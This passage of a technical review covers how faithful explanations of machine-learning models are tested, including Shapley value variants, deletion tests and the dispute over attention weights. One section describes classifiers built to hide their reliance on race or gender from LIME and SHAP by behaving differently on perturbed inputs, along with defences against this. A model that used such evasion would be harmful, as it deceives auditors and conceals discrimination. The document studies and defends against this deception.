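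Neither version of Shapley values avoids this result. In the simpler example, let $z$ and $\eta$ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and take the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$, for which the output is 1. The marginal Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the suppressor $x_2$ gets all the credit. The conditional values are 0.5 each, because $z$ can't be determined from either input alone.

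Wilming and colleagues found a few methods that give the suppressor a score of zero. One is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example, the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the copied-feature example, however, $a$ and $b$ both score 0.25, so the unused copy gets as much credit as the feature the model uses.

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They criticise deletion tests because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a method that highlights suppressors appears faithful. But such a method is faithful, since the model does depend on the suppressor. The mistake is to infer from this dependence that the feature is evidence about the target. In a hiring model, for example, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may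 mean that the model uses the attribute as evidence about candidates, or that it uses the attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows how easily the two questions become confused. If $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the target, the model $x_1 + x_2$ recovers $y$ perfectly. They say that intervening on $x_2$ would not change the output. This is true of an intervention in the world, where $x_1$ would move in the opposite direction and cancel the change. But if a clerk typed the wrong value for $x_2$, $x_1$ would stay the same and the output would change. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between properties and entries resolves the apparent contradiction.

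### Attempts at a middle way

Several proposals use knowledge of how the features cause one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning on observed values with interventions on the features in the world. Fixing a feature then changes the other features that it causes, but not its own causes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps conditional removal but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the copied-feature example, the scores for $a$ and $b$ depend on why the two are equal:

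| Why a and b are equal | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| a determines b | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| b determines a | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Something else determines both | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The asymmetric version can attribute the whole output to $b$, which the model does not use, because $b$ is the output's ultimate source. This may suit a biologist studying a causal chain, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric conditional values to measure the importance of genes. The asymmetric version would not help an engineer who wanted to know which input the model uses.

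*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a value function that requires no causal knowledge. It multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so impossible combinations get a value of zero. With a baseline of $x'$ and density $p$, the scores sum to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$. In the copied-feature example with a baseline of (0, 0), $a$ and $b$ get 0.25 each. The drawback is that the scores no longer explain the output alone, and a real but rare input may have tiny scores because it is rare.

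A more recent proposal deals with suppressors. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, a reading of 125 implies a 96% probability of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrate but only 3% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit.

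Martin and Haufe's method measures the importance of one feature while fixing the others by intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

If someone sets the glucose value artificially, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so knowing $C$ does not change the probability of diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. That score is correct for a reader who asks whether breakfast is related to diabetes, but it would be wrong for a hospital checking which entries its diagnostic model needs. The method also requires the causal structure of the data, which one generally cannot infer from observations alone.

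*Null importance* (2026) defines each kind of relevance separately. A feature is causally irrelevant to the target if setting it to any value leaves the target's distribution unchanged. In the breakfast example, glucose is causally irrelevant because changing a patient's glucose reading does not change whether the patient has diabetes, but the reading is still an excellent predictor of diabetes.

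### Current practice

Recent papers disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in research and in the most widely used software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published the same month, calls the conditional version standard. The software supports the first account. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, use marginal removal by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

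Much of the new work is meant to make the conditional version more practical. The foundation-model paper uses networks pretrained on many tables to estimate the conditional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* addresses the lack of reliable confidence intervals for conditional importance scores averaged over a dataset. Better estimates will help people who want to explain the data, but they don't solve the copied-feature problem, because the value of 0.25 for $b$ is already exact.

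Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which value function they used, and a deletion test requires the same information. Suppose a tester uses marginal removal to evaluate conditional Shapley values of the copied-feature model. The two features are tied, so a random tie-break puts $b$ first half the time, and the average deletion score is 0.75 instead of the best possible 0.67. The attribution would look slightly unfaithful, although it is correct for the conditional value function and the test used the marginal one.

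## Models that behave differently on real and perturbed inputs

A deletion test runs the model on one real input and many masked ones, so its score depends mostly on how the model handles masked inputs. This limits what the score can show about real inputs:

1. Apart from the original input, the test queries the model only on masked inputs.
2. If some rule reliably distinguishes masked inputs from real ones, two models can agree on every real input and still disagree on the masked ones.
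3. The test can then give very different scores to two models that behave identically in ordinary use.
4. The score is therefore not evidence about behaviour on real inputs, unless there is a separate reason to think that the model treats both kinds of input alike.

The four-input model from the deletion-curve example gave outputs of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 as features were removed, for a deletion score of 0.42. Suppose inputs with one missing feature look realistic but inputs with two or more do not. A second model could match the first on every realistic input and give any output between 0 and 1 at the last three points, so its deletion score could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.92.

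Two models can differ by accident in how they behave on perturbed inputs, for example because of their random seeds. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) starts from the published finding that LIME and SHAP can give misleading explanations of a model that behaves differently on real and perturbed inputs. The problem also affects removal tests directly. Hsia and colleagues report that a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rise sharply while its predictions and explanations on ordinary test inputs stay the same.

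Researchers designed most of the defences for LIME and SHAP, but much of the evidence also applies to deletion tests, because these tests also query the model on altered inputs.

### Sampling closer to the data

For tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, and SHAP replaces some features with values from a summary of the dataset. Both ignore how features depend on each other, so they can produce unrealistic inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) give the example of a large house with the price of a small one. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, they replace the usual sampling with generators that learn the distribution of the training data. The most effective generator, TreeEnsemble, follows a path through a randomly chosen decision tree, sets feature values along the way and fills in the rest from the data at the end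 of the path.

They tested it on three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (1,994 places in the United States). Each model relied entirely on one sensitive feature, such as race or gender, on real inputs but behaved differently on perturbed inputs. The table shows how often the explanation correctly ranked the sensitive feature first. The last column gives the results for models prepared for the new sampling.

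| Method and dataset | Usual sampling | TreeEnsemble, not anticipated | TreeEnsemble, anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

The defence worked very well for LIME on two datasets and not at all on the third, Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute the failure to strong dependencies among that dataset's features. Several are population shares that must add up to 1, so a generator that doesn't preserve this sum produces impossible records.

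The defence failed for SHAP whenever the model was designed with it in mind. One likely reason is that LIME uses complete generated records, whereas SHAP combines generated values with some of the original ones, and the two may not fit together. Deletion tests also combine replacements with original features, so the SHAP results are probably a better guide than the LIME results to how much realistic sampling would help these tests.

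A third method, IME, estimates Shapley values by averaging over many samples that contain values from real records. With its usual sampling, it ranked the sensitive feature first for 77% of COMPAS inputs and 67% of German Credit inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja consider it the most robust of the three, but on Communities and Crime it ranked the sensitive feature first for only 8% of inputs in one version of the test and 57% in another.

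Better sampling requires access to suitable data, and the generator may need tuning. Changing the sampling can also change the explanations of ordinary models. For four standard classifiers on COMPAS, TreeEnsemble changed SHAP's scores by an average of 0.01 to 0.03 per feature and LIME's by 0.08 to 0.12, so the defended version of LIME is a noticeably different attribution method.

Another way to stay near the data is to give more weight to replacement values close to the original ones. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) introduces Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives a replacement at distance $D$ from the original values a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. A large $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. A small $\sigma$ gives most of the weight to queries close to the original input, but the scores shrink towards zero and become noisier where data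 are sparse.

The question changes as well, because the scores now explain how the output differs from the average for similar inputs. If a model's output for one applicant is above the overall average but below the average for similar applicants, the sum of the scores can change from positive to negative. The applicant may want the comparison with similar applicants, but it is not a more accurate answer to the original question.

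### Detecting and discarding suspect queries

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the sampling as it is and check whether the model's answers are consistent with its behaviour on real data. Their detector, KNN-CAD, needs a set of real inputs and the model's output for each. For every query, it finds the 15 nearest real inputs and compares their outputs with the output for the query. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the furthest of these neighbours with the same output and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the furthest with a different one, the query's score is

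$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

If the distance is 1 for the same output and 3 for the other, the score is 0.75. Swapping the distances gives 0.25. If all 15 neighbours have the same output as the query, the score is 1. A low score means the model's output for the query is inconsistent with its outputs on similar real inputs.

The detector can test a whole model or filter individual queries. To test a model, CAD-Detect compares the scores of real inputs with those of the explanation method's queries. It measures the difference between the areas under the two cumulative distributions, which is in effect the average score of the real inputs minus that of the queries. The table shows this difference for models that behave consistently and models that do not.

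| Dataset | LIME, consistent | LIME, inconsistent | SHAP, consistent | SHAP, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated the two groups perfectly. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the standard deviation between runs. Carmichael and Scheirer found this range on the same three datasets, so the perfect LIME result may not hold on a fourth dataset. LIME's perturbations are less realistic than SHAP's, and even a consistent model produces odd-looking outputs on them.

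CAD-Defend filters individual queries by discarding those with low scores and drawing new ones until enough remain. In one COMPAS test with LIME, a measure of agreement between the explanation and the features the model used was 0.31 for a consistent model and 0.10 for an inconsistent one. Filtering raised the inconsistent model's figure to 0.31. In one test on Communities and Crime, however, the sensitive feature ranked second more often after filtering, but did not rank first more often.

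The filter could also remove genuine effects. In a table with 100 features, changing one decisive feature barely moves an input, so many of the perturbed input's neighbours may still have the old value of that feature and the old output. The detector would then flag a correct change in the output.

The detector worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, but realistic inputs can still be expensive or hard to collect. CAD-Detect's results became stable only with more than about 1,000 perturbations, which is costly if a company charges for each query. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test models that behave inconsistently only some of the time.

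Filtering works less well for deletion curves, because each point on the curve is the output for one particular masked input. Discarding that input leaves a gap, and a tester can sample a replacement only if the removal operator is random. Infidelity uses many random groups of features, so a tester can discard some of them, but this changes the distribution of perturbations and therefore which attribution scores best.

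### Restricting the value function to realistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, build the filter into the value function. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws replacement values as in marginal removal but averages only over the results that fall in a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr]$$

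Suppose four replacements give outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and the last two produce unrealistic inputs. The marginal value, which averages all four outputs, is 0.5, and the restricted value, which averages only the first two, is 0.8. If the model instead output 1 for both unrealistic inputs, the marginal value would rise to 0.9, but the restricted value would still be 0.8.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their restricted values also differ by at most $\delta$. Marginal removal has no such guarantee. If a share $q$ of the replacements falls outside $Z$, raising the model's output there by $K$ raises the marginal value by $qK$. Of all the sampling methods with this guarantee, ManifoldShap's is the closest to marginal removal. The distance between the two distributions is exactly $q$, so ManifoldShap departs further from marginal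 removal as it discards more replacements.

An experiment with two features correlated at 0.85 shows both the benefit and the drawback. The true model used only the first feature, and a second model matched it on realistic inputs but differed on others. The table shows how often each method wrongly ranked the second feature above the first.

| Value function | True model | Model that differs on unrealistic inputs |
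|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional removal made this mistake for over 30% of inputs even on the true model, because it gives credit to correlated features. ManifoldShap made far fewer mistakes, but its error rate rose between the two models. The guarantee rules out such a rise if the method uses exactly the region where the models agree, so the rise presumably comes from errors in estimating the region or the averages.

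Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs, using the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people or places and never ranked an unrelated feature first. The test favoured the method because the classifiers changed their behaviour at the edge of the same region that ManifoldShap used, whereas an auditor would have to guess where that edge was.

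The method also needs a region wide enough to contain inputs in which features vary separately. In the copied-feature example, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so ManifoldShap gives the unused copy a score of 0.25, just as conditional removal does. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less accurate when the data occupy a thin part of the input space. Enlarging the region helps, but it also adds inputs on which the model's behaviour is unknown.

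They also found a failure in the density-weighted value function from *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, which limits the influence of rare inputs without choosing a region. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the model be $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying $f$ by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone. $x_1$ therefore gets a score of zero when the method averages over many baselines, although it is the only feature the model uses.

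### A check to report beside the score

A good deletion score is evidence about real inputs only to the extent that the masked inputs are close to real ones. A tester can measure this by training a classifier to tell the two apart:

1. Mask a set of real inputs with the same removal operator, attribution and removal shares as the deletion test.
2. Split the data so that each real input and its masked copies are in the same half.
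3. Train a classifier on one half, with real and masked inputs given equal weight.
4. Report its accuracy on the other half beside the deletion score, separately for each share removed.

An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier can do no better than chance, and 100% means perfect separation. The figures in between also have a definite meaning. Take any two models with outputs between 0 and 1, and let $D$ be the average difference between their outputs. If $A$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, then

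$$D_{\text{masked}} \le D_{\text{real}} + (2A - 1)$$

This holds because the total variation distance between real and masked inputs is $2A - 1$, and the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ between them by at most that distance. At 50% accuracy, models that agree on real inputs must also agree on masked ones. At 75%, their average disagreement can be up to 0.5 higher on masked inputs, and at 100%, their agreement on real inputs places no limit on their disagreement on masked ones.

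In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, a classifier distinguished LIME's queries from real records with 99% accuracy on all three datasets. Its accuracy on SHAP's queries was 71% on German Credit, 82% on COMPAS and 85% on Communities and Crime. Even at 71% accuracy, average disagreement can be 0.42 higher on the queries than on real records.

No single cut-off for how accurately a classifier separates real from perturbed inputs makes a test safe. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier COMPAS experiment and measured this separation by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Misleading LIME explanations became much more common above an F1 of about 0.75, while misleading SHAP explanations increased gradually from about 0.5. A tester should therefore report the classifier's accuracy rather than a pass or fail.

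In similar earlier checks, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh reported how many of their altered texts were out-of-distribution, and Zhu and colleagues measured how easily a detector could recognise the images in their FUD test. In ordinary deletion tests on photographs, a classifier would probably recognise black patches almost perfectly after the first few steps. If so, results from those first steps alone would be more informative about real photographs than the area under the whole curve.

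High accuracy at telling masked inputs from real ones shows that a model could treat them differently, but not that it does. For instance, a model trained on masked inputs may handle black patches sensibly even though they are still easy to recognise. The tester should therefore also report the model's own accuracy on masked inputs.

Low classifier accuracy has two possible explanations besides realistic masking. The classifier may be too weak to find a difference that the tested model responds to, so the tester should try more than one kind. Or the removal operator may have removed almost nothing, which can also explain a high R-OMS score. Comparing the masked inputs with the originals would show whether it did.

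## Token removal in the dispute over attention weights

Many text models calculate attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a later step. In the simplest case, an encoder turns the words of a text into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one list of numbers per word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$ of at least 0, with all the weights summing to 1, and passes on the weighted sum

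$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

In 2019 researchers began to dispute the use of attention weights as attributions, and most of the evidence came from removing words or changing weights. The weights look like attributions because they give one number per word with no extra computation. If a classifier calls a film review negative and gives "waste" the highest weight, for example, a reader might conclude that "waste" was the reason.

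### Comparing attention with leave-one-out

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can carry information from the whole text. They ranked the words of each text by attention, gradient and leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives average correlations, with a range where the two classes differed. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

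| Task | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | LSTM: attention and gradient | Simpler model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

They then changed the weights without changing the hidden states. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 in classification, and found very different weights for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review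 was 0.01 both times. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words determine that classification.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a narrower question: do the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever words those states stand for? They set the weights in a chosen set $S$ to zero and rescaled the others so that they still summed to 1:

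$$\alpha'_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i} \qquad (t \notin S)$$

Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. In the models that applied attention to whole sentences, erasing the highest weight changed between about 9% and 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasing the highest weight nor erasing a randomly chosen one changed the decision. When only one of the two erasures changed it, it was usually that of the highest weight. On one dataset, only erasing the highest weight changed the decision in 8.7% of cases, and only erasing the random one did in 1.3%.

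Serrano and Smith suspected that redundancy explained some of the unchanged decisions, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. They therefore erased weights one after another until the decision changed. They compared erasing in order of attention weight with erasing in random order, by gradient (the derivative of the decision with respect to each weight), and by gradient times attention. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

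If removing a smaller set of weights than the one attention picks changes the decision, that is a counterexample to the idea that attention finds the smallest such set. This argument doesn't depend on an outside standard of importance. But the gradient order had an advantage, because the test changes weights and a derivative with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing it.

The number of attention weights that had to be erased depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, it was often nearly all of them. Convolutional encoders, which mix in only a few neighbouring words, required far fewer erasures, and models without an encoder required fewer still. In models without an encoder, erasing weights in order of attention worked about as well as erasing them in order of gradient, or better. Recurrent encoders apparently spread the evidence over many hidden states, so no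 single one is needed.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each text. In a two-class model, it is easy to find different weights that give the same output, because the output depends only on a weighted average of one number per word. If three words have the numbers 4, 4 and 0, the weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give an average of 3.2, and so do 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The word with the most weight changes, but in both cases it supports the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention offers one of several possible explanations.

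"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed four tests. One replaced the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the model needed attention. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both as test cases. Another test trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. For hospital notes of patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone changed the weights a lot, so finding different weights for those notes was weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

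A third test trained a full adversary, a single model with the same parameters for every text, to match the original's outputs while attending to different words. The adversaries were about as accurate as the originals, and their attention weights differed from the originals' by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, though the per-text search had exaggerated the difference. An adversary is also a different network from the original, so each set of weights could be faithful to its own model.

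The last test gave fixed weights to a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
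| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights always helped the simple model, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that learned attention marks words that are informative about the label, but weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on those words, because the simple model is a different model. The EVAL-X evaluator had the same weakness.

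### A word, a weight or a hidden state

The two sides were partly talking past each other, since their tests removed different things.

| What the tester removes | What happens to the rest | How the result may be unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| A word from the text | The model recomputes every hidden state and weight | The text may be ungrammatical |
| An attention weight, with rescaling | The hidden states stay, including traces of the word in its neighbours | The attention layer might never produce such weights |
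| A hidden state, replaced by zeros | The other weights and hidden states stay | The weighted sum is smaller than usual |

Removing an attention weight $\alpha_i$ and removing its hidden state $h_i$ differ only in whether the remaining weights are rescaled. Setting $h_i$ to zero leaves the sum $\sum_{t \neq i} \alpha_t h_t$. Setting $\alpha_i$ to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to one gives the same vector divided by $1 - \alpha_i$, which makes it ten times as long when $\alpha_i = 0.9$. Serrano and Smith rescaled to avoid vectors closer to zero than any produced during training.

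Rescaling makes the remaining weights sum to one but doesn't restore the original distribution. With weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, erasing the first changes the others to 0.60 and 0.40, though both words originally had little weight. After hundreds of erasures, the model's decision depends on words that started with almost no weight. Jain and Wallace conceded that their alternative weights might similarly be unlikely under the attention layer itself. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports a stricter objection, that nobody can intervene on attention while keeping all the other variables the same. This is computationally possible, and both teams did it, but the resulting combination of weights and hidden states may never occur in ordinary use.

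Deleting one word is usually the mildest of these changes, at least in a long text. It is also the only one that tests whether the words highlighted in a heatmap are important, as a reader would assume. Erasing a word's attention weight leaves its influence on its neighbours' hidden states in place, so a small effect does not show that the word was unimportant.

### Whether leave-one-out should be the standard

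Leave-one-out gives redundant words low scores because removing one leaves the others in place. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for the model's prediction. Attention might give both words high weights and therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out, even though the leave-one-out scores are the ones that are wrong.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that leave-one-out scores and attention weights are not Shapley values, except in degenerate cases. A Shapley value averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words can be added, whereas leave-one-out covers only the orders in which that word comes last, a share of $1/n$ for $n$ words. Their alternative, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much can flow through each word.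 Within one layer, these flows are Shapley values of the total flow, not of the model's prediction, so the proof does not guarantee that a word with a large flow affected the output.

Kendall's τ can also exaggerate disagreement, as *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) illustrates with sentiment classification. Suppose one method scores five words 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both methods score the first word far above the rest, yet τ is −0.2, while the Pearson correlation is above 0.99.

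Jain and Wallace did not treat leave-one-out as ground truth, and they argued that noise from unimportant words did not explain its weak agreement with attention. Such noise should affect every comparison equally, but leave-one-out and gradients agreed with each other better than either did with attention, except on one set of sentence pairs. Attention also agreed better with leave-one-out in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average, although the texts and their redundant words were the same. In recurrent models, the weak agreement is therefore more likely to come from the encoder mixing words together than from a flaw in leave-one-out. This argument does not carry over to transformers, the architecture of current language models, because *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found low correlations among all the methods it compared on a transformer, which leaves no agreed ranking for attention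 to match.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The 2019 results come from small models with one or two attention layers on top of an encoder. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate weights. Each layer also mixes the hidden states again. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support.

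Attention sinks in transformers are also a clear case of high attention without content. A sink is a token, often the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever it means. In an experiment in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), positions that required no input from the attention layer put 99.29% of their attention weight on the first token, whose value vector (the content it adds to the sum) was close to zero. Setting that vector to exactly zero would barely change the sum. Removing the token's weight and rescaling the others, as in 2019, multiplied them by about 140 and changed the output substantially. The token's apparent importance therefore depends on whether the tester removes its value vector or its attention weight.

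Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of removing it, raising the weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small language models. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama, and the results elsewhere were mixed or slightly harmful. They confirmed the increase only over a distance of five tokens, while the null results were at distances of 40 to 90, so this is only modest evidence that attention has little causal effect.

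Removing whole attention heads, now a common approach, does not resolve the dispute either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that later parts of the network can partly compensate for a missing head, to a degree that varies by input. Removing a head may therefore have little effect even if the head normally contributes to the output.

Individual attention heads can still be useful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, where one head attends to the three field-goal distances and two others attend to apparently unrelated text. Averaging over heads obscures this difference. The paper's method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head from the measured effects of random removals, then scores new texts from attention alone. It predicts removal effects about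 as well as methods that carry out many removals for each text. Attention thus contains information about the effects of removal, but AT2 needs removal experiments to learn how much each head should count.

### Removing words in proportion to their scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove or keep whole words and ignore the sizes of the scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed softer versions, partly to keep the input closer to the training distribution. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. For a word with a score $a$ between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each of these numbers with probability $a$ and sets the rest to zero. Soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) keeps each with probability $1 - a$.

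The test of each metric was how often it scored a real attribution above a random one. The rate was 52.9% for Soft-NC and 46.2% for Soft-NS, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% for the older versions. The soft metrics did better, but chance alone would give 50%. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low figures. A partly zeroed embedding also doesn't match any word's embedding, so soft removal may take inputs as far outside the model's training distribution as hard removal does.

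*ReAGent* (2024) applied Soft-NS and Soft-NC to generative language models, and *Noiser* (2025) used their sum as its overall faithfulness score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that both metrics favour methods that give high scores overall, whether or not they score the right words highest. Under Soft-NS, the average score determines the expected share of words kept, so such a method keeps more of the text and preserves the output better. Under Soft-NC, the same method removes more of the text and changes the output more, which also counts in its favour.

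The table shows uncorrected Soft-NS scores for an eight-billion-parameter Llama on film reviews. Value Zeroing scores a token by the effect of zeroing its representation. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients and attention.

| Attribution | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
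| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, simply because they kept the most words.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$ (here an exponent, not an attention weight), chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

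Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16. Without correction, the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 1.58. With $\pi = 0.395$, the first method's scores are raised to the power 2 and the second's to the power 1, which makes the two methods identical. The tester repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the curve. Raising the scores to a power doesn't change the order of the words. A score of zero also stays zero, so a method that gives half the words zero can never keep more than half of them.

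### How attention ranks after the correction

Huang and Chan compared last-layer attention with other methods on film reviews, yes-or-no questions and open-ended generation. The ranks below include a random attribution, and the brackets give the scores of attention and the random attribution.

| Model | Corrected Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4th of 9 (0.461, 0.365) | 4th of 9 (0.507, 0.499) |
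| Llama, 8 billion | 6th of 9 (0.493, 0.427) | 7th of 9 (0.768, 0.779) |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1st of 8 (0.619, 0.510) | 2nd of 8 (0.416, 0.377) |

Attention's one result below chance comes from a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Soft-NC divides the change in output by the change caused by setting the whole input to zero. On BoolQ with the smaller Llama, attention scored 1.574, random 1.888 and Grad-ELLM 2.398, so partly masked texts changed the output more than blank ones did. The model's response to a blank input, which it was not trained on, inflates these scores. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.567, almost the same as Value Zeroing, which ranks first with 0.568, and Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing how many layers it used for each model and dataset with the same metrics they used to compare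 the methods.

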